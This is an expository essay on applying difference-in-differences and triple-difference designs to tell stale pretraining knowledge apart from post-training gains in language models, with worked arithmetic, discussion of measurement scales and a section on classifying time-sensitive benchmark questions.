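# Difference-in-differences designs for separating stale knowledge from post-training effects in language models

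## Why an old model's low score is hard to interpret

A language model trained on text from 2020 or earlier will probably do badly on a test from 2026, and there are two possible explanations. The facts in its training text may be out of date, or its post-training, the later training that turned it into a usable assistant, may have been weak. Difference-in-differences, a method economists use to separate a policy's effect from differences that existed before it, offers a way to tell these explanations apart. It compares how much an older model and a recent model improve during post-training, both on questions whose answers change with time and on questions whose answers stay the same.

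### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers turn a network into a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. Šekrst (2026) explains in *Who Put the I in AI?* that nothing in this objective separates questions from answers, so a base model may well continue a question with another question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model printed George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and an executive order. A grader who expects a short answer might mark this reply wrong even though it contains the right name.

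Post-training comes next and turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example dialogues where an assistant answers well. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly. The data, method and settings of one such run make up its recipe. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. OpenAI's early InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 written demonstrations, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), though modern recipes often use millions of examples. For OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, Šekrst counts about 0.6 billion tokens of example dialogue against 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. So most of the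 facts in a model presumably come from pretraining, while post-training mainly changes how the model answers.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its pretraining text stops. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) lists September 2020 for Pythia, a family of research models, and December 2023 for OLMo 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. These dates are approximate. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) notes that even a fresh web crawl contains outdated pages, and that removing near-duplicates can obscure which version of a document survived. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues ran dated texts through several models and recorded perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The point where perplexity starts to rise marks an effective cutoff, which is often well before the stated one.

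These estimates can also conflict. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the perplexity method gives September 2018, while a method based on the verb tenses the model associates with each year gives 2024. So it is safer to refer to a model's knowledge vintage, the period up to which it learned about the world from its pretraining text, than to one exact date.

### Why researchers choose old base models

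Anyone who wants to measure what post-training does needs a starting point that has not had any. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost any base model would do. Since then the web has filled with the output of assistants, and the web is where most pretraining text comes from. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from 5.1 million pages that the share of crawlable pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text went from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The growth sped up too, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year afterwards. This is a share of pages, and developers filter and reweight what they collect, so it does not directly give the share in any one model's training data. (The pages of the best-connected sites stood at 11.6%, those of the least-connected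 at 27.5%.)

A base model that learned from such pages may already imitate an assistant. It has then been partially treated, because pretraining has supplied some of what post-training would, and comparing the model before and after post-training understates the effect of post-training. It is unclear how far recent base models show this, since Šekrst expected OLMo 2's newer corpus to teach its base model the chatbot's stock denial of consciousness but found no such effect.

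Developers also put instruction data into pretraining on purpose, a practice that *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes as increasingly common. The researchers ran their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data, and on Llama-2-7B, a stronger model that came with no such guarantee. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) went further back for their main base model, to OpenAI's davinci-002. They likened it to "pre-nuclear steel", which is uncontaminated because it was made before atomic testing.

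The text a model was pretrained on matters here because its effects may survive post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Text about AI made the models behave worse when a prompt cast them as an AI assistant. Extra text about well-behaved AI made them behave better, and this improvement persisted through post-training.

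Instead of using old text, developers can clean new text. Microsoft AI (2026) used no model-written data in pretraining its MAI-Thinking-1 model and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected. This keeps the model's knowledge current, but it depends on detectors, which a corpus from 2020 doesn't need. Detectors produce both false positives and false negatives, at rates that vary with language and type of site, so Visokay and colleagues had to build a statistical correction into their estimates.

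### What the old text costs

An old model provides a clean starting point, but its knowledge is stale. Some facts that were right at the model's vintage are wrong by the date of the test, and newer facts are missing. An old corpus also has effects other than staleness, and the clearest demonstrations of these use models with vintages far earlier than 2020.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter base model on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The 1930 model did worse than its twin on standard tests, but the gap shrank by roughly half when the team removed questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930. They suspect that the rest comes from errors in scanned text and a different mix of subjects. In separate experiments, models trained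 on conventionally scanned pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of those pages.

The phrasing of test items also affects scores. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adapted HellaSwag, a test in which a model must pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The paper removed the items that needed modern knowledge, then rewrote the rest in an older style. The rewriting had a much larger effect than the filtering. It raised the scores of most of the historical models and lowered those of the modern ones.

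A five-year gap will lower scores less than a ninety-year gap, and a 2020 web corpus has almost no scanning errors. But both comparisons involve only base models, so an old model can lose many points before any post-training, and some of that loss is unrelated to factual knowledge.

### Two questions, four models

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has two pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the post-trained model made from it. The older pair has a knowledge vintage of September 2020, and the recent pair has one of December 2024. The researcher applies the same post-training recipe to both base models and writes two questions, each with an instruction to reply with only a number.

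The first question is how many countries belong to NATO. The answer was 30 in September 2020 and 32 at the end of 2024, after Finland and Sweden joined. This is a time-sensitive task because its correct answer depends on something that changed between the two vintages. The second question is how many cups stand on four shelves of eight cups each. This is a time-invariant task because the answer and the concepts it needs are the same at both vintages. The answer key has 32 for both questions.

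| Model | Time-sensitive: members of NATO (key: 32) | Time-invariant: cups on the shelves (key: 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Older base | More quiz questions; if a number appears, 30 | More quiz questions; if a number appears, 32 |
| Older post-trained | "30", wrong | "32", right |
| Recent base | Often "32", sometimes with stray text | Often "32", sometimes with stray text |
| Recent post-trained | "32", right | "32", right |

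The older base model continues each question as if it were the start of a quiz sheet, so it gets no credit for either. After post-training, the model gives a well-formed answer to both questions, but only the cups answer earns a point because the NATO answer, "30", is out of date. The gain, meaning the post-trained model's score minus its base model's score on the same items, is one point for cups and zero for NATO, although post-training worked equally well in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the NATO question would conclude that post-training had failed.

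The recent pair has the opposite problem. Its base model was trained on text full of short answers to short questions, and it often answers correctly without post-training. Post-training can therefore add little, so the pair's gain is small on both questions.

So stale knowledge can mask the older pair's gain, while partial treatment can mask the recent pair's. The two distortions could cancel out, and a researcher would then see equal gains, though neither would fairly measure what the post-training recipe can do.

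### What researchers want from the eight cells

A real test has hundreds of questions of each kind, so each cell holds a percentage of correct answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on time-sensitive questions the older pair goes from 20% to 35% and the recent pair from 40% to 65%. On time-invariant questions, the older pair goes from 30% to 50% and the recent pair from 35% to 58%. It is easy to confuse three questions about these results, which draw on different cells.

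- How much of the gap between the two post-trained models existed before post-training? On time-sensitive questions that gap is 30 points, and the base models were already 20 points apart. Two thirds of it, in other words, was there from the start.
- Does the same post-training do more for a fresher base model? The gains on time-sensitive questions are 15 points for the older pair and 25 for the recent one. The 10 points between them are the difference-in-differences.
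- Does the extra gain on time-sensitive tasks come from knowledge vintage? On time-invariant questions the recent pair also gained more, by 3 points, and fresher facts cannot explain that. Taking the 3 away from the 10 leaves 7, the triple difference, which is the most that one could put down to vintage, and only if everything else about the two pairs affects both kinds of question alike.

Answering the question about the starting gap requires a fair way to test a base model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that a model can serve as a rudimentary assistant straight after pretraining, and how well it does so depends a good deal on the prompt. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for five small comparison models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five. The examples raised the scores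 by between 8 and 23 points without any change to the models, a shift as large as the gaps in the invented case.

The question about fresher base models requires giving older and newer models the same post-training, which is difficult. Levine and colleagues did not use ready-made chat data on their 1930 model because it would have introduced modern facts, style and expectations of what an assistant is. Yan and colleagues avoided existing instruction data for a similar reason and wrote a new set for every cutoff year. Using one recipe for all models risks teaching the older model facts from after its cutoff. Separate recipes reduce that risk, but then a difference between the two pairs' gains may come from the recipes.

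### Which cells existing studies fill

As of October 2026, no published study appears to fill all eight cells with one recipe and a validated split between the two kinds of task. The existing evidence comes from studies done for other purposes, and each fills only some of the cells.

The DatedGPT models come closest. Yan and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens each, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, and released a base and a post-trained version of each. Apart from the separate instruction data, two problems make the effect of post-training hard to infer from their tables. First, they tested the base models with five worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models with none. On ARC-Easy, the 2024 base model scores 71.6, while its post-trained version scores 49.6 in one table and 52.0 in another. The missing examples could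 account for all of this drop of about 20 points. Second, they did not sort their tests by whether the answers change with time.

Other studies lack part of the comparison. The talkie-lm release page offers the 1930 base model, a post-trained version of it and the modern base twin, but no post-trained version of the twin. Šekrst has an old base model, a newer base model and post-trained versions of the newer one, but none of the old one. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) covers nine models on dated facts, each in a base and a post-trained version, but does not compare an older vintage with a newer one.

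*NewTerm* (2024) covers vintage and kind of task but not the effect of post-training. It compared older and newer versions of the same model series on recently coined terms. Scores rose by 10.70 points on terms the newer versions had learned and by 5.37 on terms they had not. One would expect a larger gain on learned terms if knowledge vintage matters, but the selection of terms helped to produce this difference, because a term counted as learned only if the newer models had already done clearly better on it in a related measurement.

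Studies that use difference-in-differences do not all fill the same cells. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares company earnings calls from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, with other models as the control, to test whether cutoffs explain why models disagree about the same call. DeepSeek's disagreement with the consensus rose by 0.020 after the cutoff, against an average of 0.46, and Qwen's did not change. These results bear on whether a cutoff changes how a model reads a text, but they do not show what post-training adds.

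## The arithmetic of the comparison and what it assumes

Eight scores allow many subtractions, and most of them are no help in deciding whether stale knowledge or weak post-training lies behind a low score. Let Y(v, s, k) be the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. Here v is the vintage of its pair (older or recent), s is its training stage (base or post) and k is the kind of task (sensitive or invariant). The gain G, the difference-in-differences D and the triple difference T are then

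G(v, k) = Y(v, post, k) − Y(v, base, k)

D(k) = G(recent, k) − G(older, k)

T = D(sensitive) − D(invariant)

Formulas that hold for both kinds of task leave out the k.

### Splitting the gap between the post-trained models

A post-trained model's score equals its base model's score plus its gain, simply because the gain is the difference between the two. Writing this out for both pairs and subtracting the older from the recent gives

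Y(recent, post) − Y(older, post)

= [Y(recent, base) + G(recent)] − [Y(older, base) + G(older)]

= [Y(recent, base) − Y(older, base)] + D

So the gap between the post-trained models is the gap between the base models plus the difference-in-differences. The invented scores from before give 30 = 20 + 10 on time-sensitive questions and 8 = 5 + 3 on time-invariant ones.

This equation is an identity, so it holds for any eight numbers and no experiment could contradict it. It divides the final gap into the gap that existed before post-training and the change during post-training, without explaining either. The first part includes the effects of stale knowledge and of any other difference between the base models, such as their size or the quality of their training text. The second part, D, includes the effects of whatever made the two gains differ.

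### If the effects simply add

The textbook model behind difference-in-differences is additive. Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, write an untreated outcome as the sum of a constant, a period effect, a group effect, and noise. For language models, the group is the model's vintage and the period is its training stage. Suppose the recent base model scores a, stale knowledge lowers the older pair's scores by d points, and post-training adds p points to any model.

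| | Base | Post-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pair | a | a + p | p |
| Older pair | a − d | a − d + p | p |

Staleness lowers both of the older pair's scores by the same d, so subtracting the base score removes it, however large it is, and D is zero. The recent pair is then unnecessary, because the older pair's gain correctly measures the effect of post-training.

Staleness that only subtracts a fixed number of points therefore can't produce a non-zero D. Apart from sampling error, a non-zero D means that the recipes differ, that the effect of post-training depends on the base model (an interaction), or that the measurement is flawed. The NATO question was an example of interaction, because the same post-training earned a point only where the number was up to date. The original worry that stale knowledge can hide good post-training is thus a claim that the effects do not add.

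### What replaces parallel trends

In economics, the second difference is usually over time. For example, if one state raises its minimum wage and a neighbouring state does not, a researcher compares how wages changed in each. The researcher cannot observe what would have happened in the first state without the increase, and estimates it by assuming parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, define this as the assumption that average untreated outcomes would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

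Some studies replace time with another kind of variation, including one on airline pricing that Athey and Imbens mention. Replacing time with training stage changes the logic quite a lot. A base model is a fixed file, so without post-training its score on the same test would not change. The untreated trend is zero for both pairs, so parallel trends holds trivially. But both pairs receive the treatment, so no untreated group can act as a control. Each gain is a before-and-after estimate of what post-training did to one model, and D is the difference between two such effects.

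To put that difference down to stale knowledge, one needs an assumption about gains. Imagine the older pair with knowledge as fresh as the recent pair's and everything else about it unchanged, and let G\*(older) be its gain in that case. The equal-gains assumption is that G\*(older) = G(recent). Substituting this into the definition of D gives

D = G\*(older) − G(older)

which is the gain that staleness cost the older pair. Nobody can observe G\*(older), just as nobody can observe the first state without its wage rise. Economists do at least have earlier years in which to see whether the two states moved together, though Roth and Sant'Anna caution that parallel movement before a policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel movement after it. A model pair has a single "before".

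*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent in language-model research that keeps the usual assumption. It estimates how much better a model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. The study uses Pythia and its checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. The treated group is a batch of passages that the model trains on at a given step, and the control group is held-out text that it never trains on. The outcome is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a passage. The estimate is the batch's average change in log-likelihood since the checkpoint just before its treatment, minus the change for the held-out text over the same checkpoints.

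Lesci and colleagues state two assumptions for the difference-in-differences estimate. The first is that, without training on the batch, performance on it would have changed as much as performance on the held-out text. The second is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Comparing the batch with held-out text only once would require the stronger assumption that both are random samples from the same distribution. That assumption fails if, for instance, developers remove duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text. Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation was stronger and more persistent in larger models and depended on data order and learning rate. These trends were stable enough across model sizes to predict memorisation in large models from small ones.

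So the method works on language models, but that study's setting suited it better than a comparison of four models does. The study had an untreated group and many measurements before treatment, and the shuffled order of the training text came close to random assignment. In a four-model comparison, knowledge vintage changes along with everything else that changed between two releases.

### The assumptions and the bias when each fails

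All the ways in which D can mislead fit into one equation. On a given kind of task, the measured gain of pair v is

G(v) = P(v) − L(v) − M(v) + E(v, post) − E(v, base)

P(v) is what its recipe would add to its base model if that model had fresh knowledge and no earlier practice as an assistant. L(v) is the gain lost to staleness, which is zero for the recent pair. M(v) is the part of the gain that pretraining has already supplied, and the E terms are measurement errors at each stage. Subtracting the older pair's equation from the recent pair's gives

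D = L(older) + [P(recent) − P(older)] − [M(recent) − M(older)] + [E(recent, post) − E(recent, base) − E(older, post) + E(older, base)]

The comparison is meant to estimate L(older), which is 10 points in the examples below. The equal-gains assumption holds exactly when the three brackets sum to zero. That could happen by luck if the errors offset each other, but a researcher would rather argue that each bracket is zero, and each requires a different argument.

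The first bracket is zero only if both pairs had the same recipe and would respond to it equally. If the recent pair's recipe is stronger by 6 points, D is 16 rather than 10. Measuring how much real recipes differ requires the experiments that exchange post-training between model versions. But if a shared recipe teaches the older model facts from after its vintage, the older pair gains points for knowledge that the recent base model already had, and D understates how much staleness would have lowered the older model's score without this help.

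If a researcher instead wants to rank two recipes, each applied to its own base model, the difference between the recipes is the quantity to estimate and L(older) is the bias.

Two base models can still gain different amounts from the same recipe, even if their knowledge is equally fresh. The recent base model may be larger or have trained for longer, and a more capable model might learn more from the same examples, but it may also have less room to improve. If the recent base model scores 92%, it can gain at most 8 points, so if the older pair gains 20, D is −12 or lower however good the recipe is.

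Partial treatment enters through the second bracket. Say the older base model has had no practice as an assistant, while pretraining has already given the recent one m of the points that post-training would otherwise add. If post-training brings the recent model to the same final score anyway, its gain is smaller by m, and

D = L(older) − m

With m = 10, the two distortions cancel and D is zero. In the identity, partial treatment leaves the gap between the post-trained models unchanged but shifts m points of it from D to the gap between the base models.

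Some measurement errors cancel out. An error common to all four models drops out at the first subtraction, and one that affects both base models equally drops out at the second. The bias comes from errors peculiar to one model. Suppose a researcher tests all four models without worked examples in the prompt. This lowers the older base model's score by 12 points, because its training text contained few quizzes of that form, and the recent base model's by only 4. The older pair's gain is then too large by 12 and the recent pair's by 4, which puts an error of −8 into D. An error of that size is quite plausible, given how much worked examples raised scores in the *DatedGPT* study. Giving every model the same prompt does not ensure equal measurement, because the prompt can suit one base model better than another.

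### What the third difference removes

The last assumption concerns the triple difference. Let B(k) be the sum of the three brackets on tasks of kind k. On time-invariant tasks staleness costs nothing, by definition, so D(invariant) = B(invariant), and

T = L(older, sensitive) + B(sensitive) − B(invariant)

B can be nonzero as long as it is the same on both kinds of task. Olden and Møen (2022) established this in *The triple difference estimator* for economics, where they found that many published articles had relied on intuition for it. Their 2020 working paper, *The Triple Difference Estimator*, already explains that subtracting one biased difference-in-differences from another gives an unbiased result if the bias is the same in both, so this one assumption is enough.

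If the recent recipe is 6 points stronger on everything, D is 16 on time-sensitive tasks and 6 on time-invariant ones, so T = 16 − 6 = 10, the full effect of staleness. But if its developers added a lot of training in mathematics, it might be 6 points stronger on questions of fact and 14 points stronger on arithmetic. If all the time-invariant tasks are arithmetic, then T = 16 − 14 = 2, which understates the effect of staleness by 8 points.

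*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) states the assumption in general form. Groups may follow different trends, and so may subgroups, as long as the gap between subgroups moves in parallel across groups. For language models, the recent pair may therefore gain more on everything, and post-training may have less effect on time-sensitive questions in both pairs. The estimate is biased if the recent pair has an advantage that is unrelated to vintage and larger on one kind of task.

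Economists usually choose a comparison subgroup that the policy does not affect. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2025) drops this requirement and shows that, when the policy affects both subgroups, the triple difference identifies only how much more it affected one than the other. Because post-training affects both kinds of task, T can't measure how well post-training works. But staleness doesn't affect time-invariant tasks, so T can measure how much staleness altered the gain. D(invariant) is more useful for ranking recipes because it excludes staleness, although unequal base models, partial treatment and measurement errors can still distort it.

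Caron also shows that subgroups can differ in their sensitivity to a treatment for reasons unrelated to what defines them, which limits what one can say about the cause of a difference between them. She reanalysed data from a 1994 study by Gruber on whether employers could pass the cost of mandatory childbirth insurance on to the workers likely to use it. The plain triple difference seemed to suggest that they could, but the evidence was weaker once Caron allowed for other differences between the groups. Similarly, time-sensitive questions often ask for a name or a number, while time-invariant ones often ask for a calculation, so a non-zero T could reflect that difference in form.

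Any adjustment for the form or difficulty of the questions has to use the mix of the group of interest in both difference-in-differences. Here that means weighting the time-invariant questions to match the difficulty of the time-sensitive ones. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that, in general, adjusting each difference-in-differences separately and then subtracting fails because each one averages over its own mix of cases. Suppose the bias B is 2 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones in both sets, and hard questions make up 70% of the time-sensitive set and 30% of the time-invariant set. The average bias is then 7.6 points in the first set and 4.4 in the second. Subtracting leaves a spurious 3.2 points, even though the bias cancels exactly within each level of difficulty.

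### Knowledge that a base model has but does not express

The result of the comparison depends on the scale used for the scores, which so far has been percentage points. A simple model of post-training shows why. Suppose a test score is the share of answers a language model has learned, multiplied by the share of those it expresses in a form that earns credit. Post-training adds no facts but raises the expressed share from 0.5 in the base model to 0.9. The older model has learned 40% of the answers and the recent one 80%.

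| | Older pair | Recent pair | Recent minus older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score (%) | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Post-trained score (%) | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| Gain in points | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Gain in natural logarithms | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.81 | 1.35 | 0.54 |

If the same post-training recipe multiplies two models' scores by 1.8, and the models started 20 points apart, the difference-in-differences is 16 points when computed on the raw scores but zero when computed on their logarithms. Log-odds are a third scale, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

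Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If the older model had known 80% of the answers, it would have gained 32 points, so the equal-gains assumption holds and 16 points is exactly the gain it lost to staleness. The zero in logarithms means that the recipe was equally effective in both cases, so the 16 points are not evidence of weaker post-training in the older pair.

The multiplication depends on how many of the questions that post-training unlocks concern facts the older model lacks. Post-training unlocks 32 questions in every hundred for the recent model, and the older model lacks 40 of the answers the recent model knows, or half of them. If the unlocked questions fall evenly across what the recent model knows, half of them concern facts the older model lacks, so the older model gains 16 and D is 16. If none of them concern missing facts, the older model gains the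 full 32 and D is zero, as in the additive model. If all of them do, the older model gains nothing and D is 32. The amount of staleness and the post-training recipe are the same in all three cases. A researcher can tell which case is closest from a record of which questions each model got right, but not from the four averages alone.

The triple difference has the same weakness. Suppose the recent model has learned twice as many answers of each kind only because it is larger, so that it has 40% against 20% on time-sensitive questions and 80% against 40% on time-invariant ones. With the same rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the gains are 16 and 8 points on time-sensitive questions and 32 and 16 points on time-invariant ones. D is therefore 8 points for the first kind and 16 for the second, which makes T −8 points. In logarithms, both values of D and T are zero. The condition "shifting gains equally on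 both kinds of task" therefore has to hold on the scale the researcher uses, and a model that has learned proportionally more of everything does not satisfy it when gains are measured in points.

### Scales that change the sign

A different scale can also reverse a result. Suppose post-training raises an older model's accuracy from 5% to 12% and a recent model's from 50% to 60%. The gains are 7 and 10 points, so D is +3 points and post-training appears to have helped the recent model more. In log-odds, the older model goes from −2.94 to −1.99 and the recent one from 0 to 0.41, so the gains are 0.95 and 0.41 and D is about −0.55. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.6 for the older model and 1.5 for the recent one.

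Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in psychology using a hypothetical memory experiment in which recall fell faster in one condition than in the other between 5 and 20 seconds. This doesn't establish that forgetting was faster in that condition, because recall is only an indicator of what is in memory, and the relation between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible relations. The difference in forgetting remained in two of them, disappeared in one, and reversed in one. A language model's probability of answering correctly is an indicator in the same sense when the goal is to measure how much post-training improved the model.

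*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, increasing speed by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if you were going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if you were going 60. The paper calls an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale would make it disappear. Such a change can also create an interaction, so equal gains in points do not establish equal improvement in the underlying quantity. Wagenmakers and colleagues use response times to show that this problem can arise well away from any floor or ceiling, although people tend to associate it with scores near 0% or 100%.

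Only interactions that cross over keep their sign on every order-preserving scale, because changing between such scales can't reverse the order of two scores. For language models, that would mean post-training raising one pair's score and lowering the other's, or the base models and the post-trained models ranking in opposite orders. For other interactions, Loftus found that some knowledge of the curve relating ability to score can help. If scores flatten out as the underlying ability grows, a larger gain from a higher starting point must also be a larger gain in ability, and the +3 points above would be trustworthy. This inference fails on an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Log-odds correspond to such a curve, which is why the result reversed.

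How often should one expect a safe case? Not very often, I would guess, is the sort of answer the arithmetic supports.

A crossover requires the difference between the two gains, or between the two vintage gaps, to be larger than their sum, which happens only if one of the two is negative. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extended Loftus's argument and concluded that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. With two pairs of models, the three effects are vintage, post-training and their interaction, which D measures. The interaction will tend to be the smallest because post-training usually helps both models and the recent model usually leads at both stages.

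Roth and Sant'Anna asked when parallel trends would hold on every order-preserving scale at once. Their algebra also applies to equal gains, with fresh-knowledge scores in place of untreated ones. Gains can be equal on every such scale in only three cases. Either assignment is random, or nothing changes between the two stages, or the two pairs behave alike on some share of the questions and post-training changes nothing on the rest. The third case is the additive case again, where post-training and staleness affect separate questions.

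When a single question is scored right or wrong, the choice of scale doesn't matter, because a new scale only relabels the two values. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that if parallel trends holds on one scale, it then holds on any other. Taking the log-odds of a model's accuracy is different because it transforms an average over many questions, which is how the 3 points turned into −0.55. Partial credit and log-likelihoods have many possible values, so changing their scale can cause the same problem even at the level of a single question.

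When random assignment is not possible, Roth and Sant'Anna leave two ways to justify a design. One is to argue for a particular scale from knowledge of the subject. In their example, a production function multiplies its inputs, which may imply parallel trends in logarithms but not in levels. The expressed-knowledge model is an argument of this kind, and it is only as good as the evidence that post-training multiplies a language model's existing knowledge.

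The other option is to make assumptions about the whole distribution of outcomes. The changes-in-changes model of Athey and Imbens does this without depending on the scale. Here, the model assumes that each question has a hidden degree of ease, and that easier questions are more likely to be answered correctly. It also assumes that post-training changes how ease translates into answers in the same way for both pairs, and that the pairs differ only in their mix of easy and hard questions. With finely graded outcomes, one can match ranks between the two groups and predict the missing distribution. With right-or-wrong outcomes, the data are just four proportions, and Athey and Imbens obtain only bounds unless they add a fairly strong assumption.

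The expressed-knowledge scores show how wide such bounds can be. The older model's score rose from 20% to 36%, so post-training made some questions answerable that were slightly too hard before. Anywhere from none to all of the recent base model's failures could have been only slightly too hard, so the predicted score for the recent post-trained model lies between 40% and 100%. Assuming that post-training corrects the same share of failures in both pairs (16 out of 80, or one fifth) narrows the prediction to 52%. The actual score was 72%, so under this assumption an identical recipe would appear to have worked 20 points better on the recent model.

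## Sorting tasks by whether their answers change with time

The triple difference needs one set of questions on which stale knowledge can lower the older pair's scores and another on which it cannot. Several research groups have published questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. They wanted to test whether models' knowledge was up to date, so they mostly sorted the questions using a single date, the date of the test. But comparing two model pairs requires the correct answer as of each pair's knowledge cutoff.

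### The FreshQA categories

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions written by researchers and paid freelancers. The questions are divided equally into four categories.

| Category | Behaviour of the answer | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never changes | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
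| Slow-changing | Changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
| Fast-changing | Changes within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres, a board-game award, most recently? | Dorfromantik |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | None, because he did not play |

Without web search, GPT-4 answered 69.0% of the never-changing questions correctly, 35.2% of the slow-changing ones and 14.4% of the fast-changing ones. We would expect this order if stale knowledge were the main difficulty. But these figures come from lenient grading, which is based only on the main answer. Strict grading, which also penalises outdated or invented details, cut GPT-4's score to 4.0% on slow-changing questions but only to 64.3% on never-changing ones.

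Part of the reason is how the model phrases its answers. In one of the paper's grading examples, the model replies that the United Nations had 193 members as of a knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The number is right, but strict grading gives no credit because the reply leaves open whether it is still right. The same reminder doesn't lower the score on a never-changing question. Codex, an OpenAI model that gave short, direct answers, lost less than two points on slow-changing questions under the strict rule. So a phrasing habit, presumably learned in post-training, can lower scores on time-sensitive tasks alone. If one pair's post-training recipe produces this habit and the other's does not, the difference is included in T and looks like an effect of staleness. Lenient grading avoids most of this problem.

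False-premise questions can't be assigned to either set as a group, because only some of them depend on recent facts. Training data that ends in 2020 can't include Djokovic missing a tournament in 2022, but it can include the fact that the United Kingdom never adopted the euro. Under lenient grading, GPT-4 correctly answered 66.9% of all false-premise questions and 83.9% of those that required only knowledge from before 2022. The base models T5 and PaLM scored between 0% and 1.6% without worked examples, and Vu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to handle such questions. Post-training can therefore greatly raise scores on these questions without adding much factual knowledge, so it would be safer to report them separately.

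### Comparing answers at two dates

The FreshQA categories describe how often an answer changes. What matters for the comparison is whether it changed between the two vintages. *CHEW* (2024), a dataset of changes in Wikipedia, defines this directly. If A(q, t) is the answer to question q at time t, the answer has changed between t₁ and t₂ when

A(q, t₁) ≠ A(q, t₂)

If t₁ and t₂ are the dates of the two vintages, every question that had an answer at both dates can be sorted by whether its answer changed. Questions about things that did not yet exist at t₁ are also time-sensitive.

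The earlier example used vintages of September 2020 and December 2024. FreshQA classifies the number of UN members as a slow-changing question, but the answer was 193 at both dates, so it is time-invariant here. It also has a never-changing question about whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family is in the public domain in the United States, though the answer changed from no to yes in 2023. An older model that answers no is giving the right answer for its vintage. Answers can also change and change back. When Vu and colleagues were writing, *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series, and it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have been right by accident.

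The answer key also needs to date from close to the recent pair's vintage. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reused 49 fast-changing FreshQA questions, 33 of which refer to 2025. Neither pair in the example could answer those from its training data, so both would gain almost nothing and D would shrink towards zero. According to the project page, FreshLLMs' *FreshQA*, the dataset is meant to be updated weekly, so a researcher can look for a release from the right month. Readers are also asked to report misclassified questions.

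Newer datasets make finer distinctions. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, replaced the FreshQA categories with twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. They also recorded whether the rate of change is itself stable; the leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, changes often during the Games and not at all between them. They had Llama 3.3 70B classify each question 13 times and took the most common label. Six graduate students then checked a sample of 240 questions. The labels matched the human judgements 76% of the time, or 81% if neighbouring classes count as a match, so most disagreements were by more than one class.

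Wrong labels have a predictable effect on the triple difference. Suppose a share f of the time-sensitive set is really time-invariant, and a share e of the time-invariant set is really time-sensitive. If the mislabelled questions are otherwise typical and all other biases cancel, then

T = (1 − f)L − eL = (1 − e − f)L

where L is the gain that staleness costs the older pair on genuinely time-sensitive questions. With L = 10 points, f = 0.2 and e = 0.1, T is 7. Careless sorting therefore makes staleness look less important than it is.

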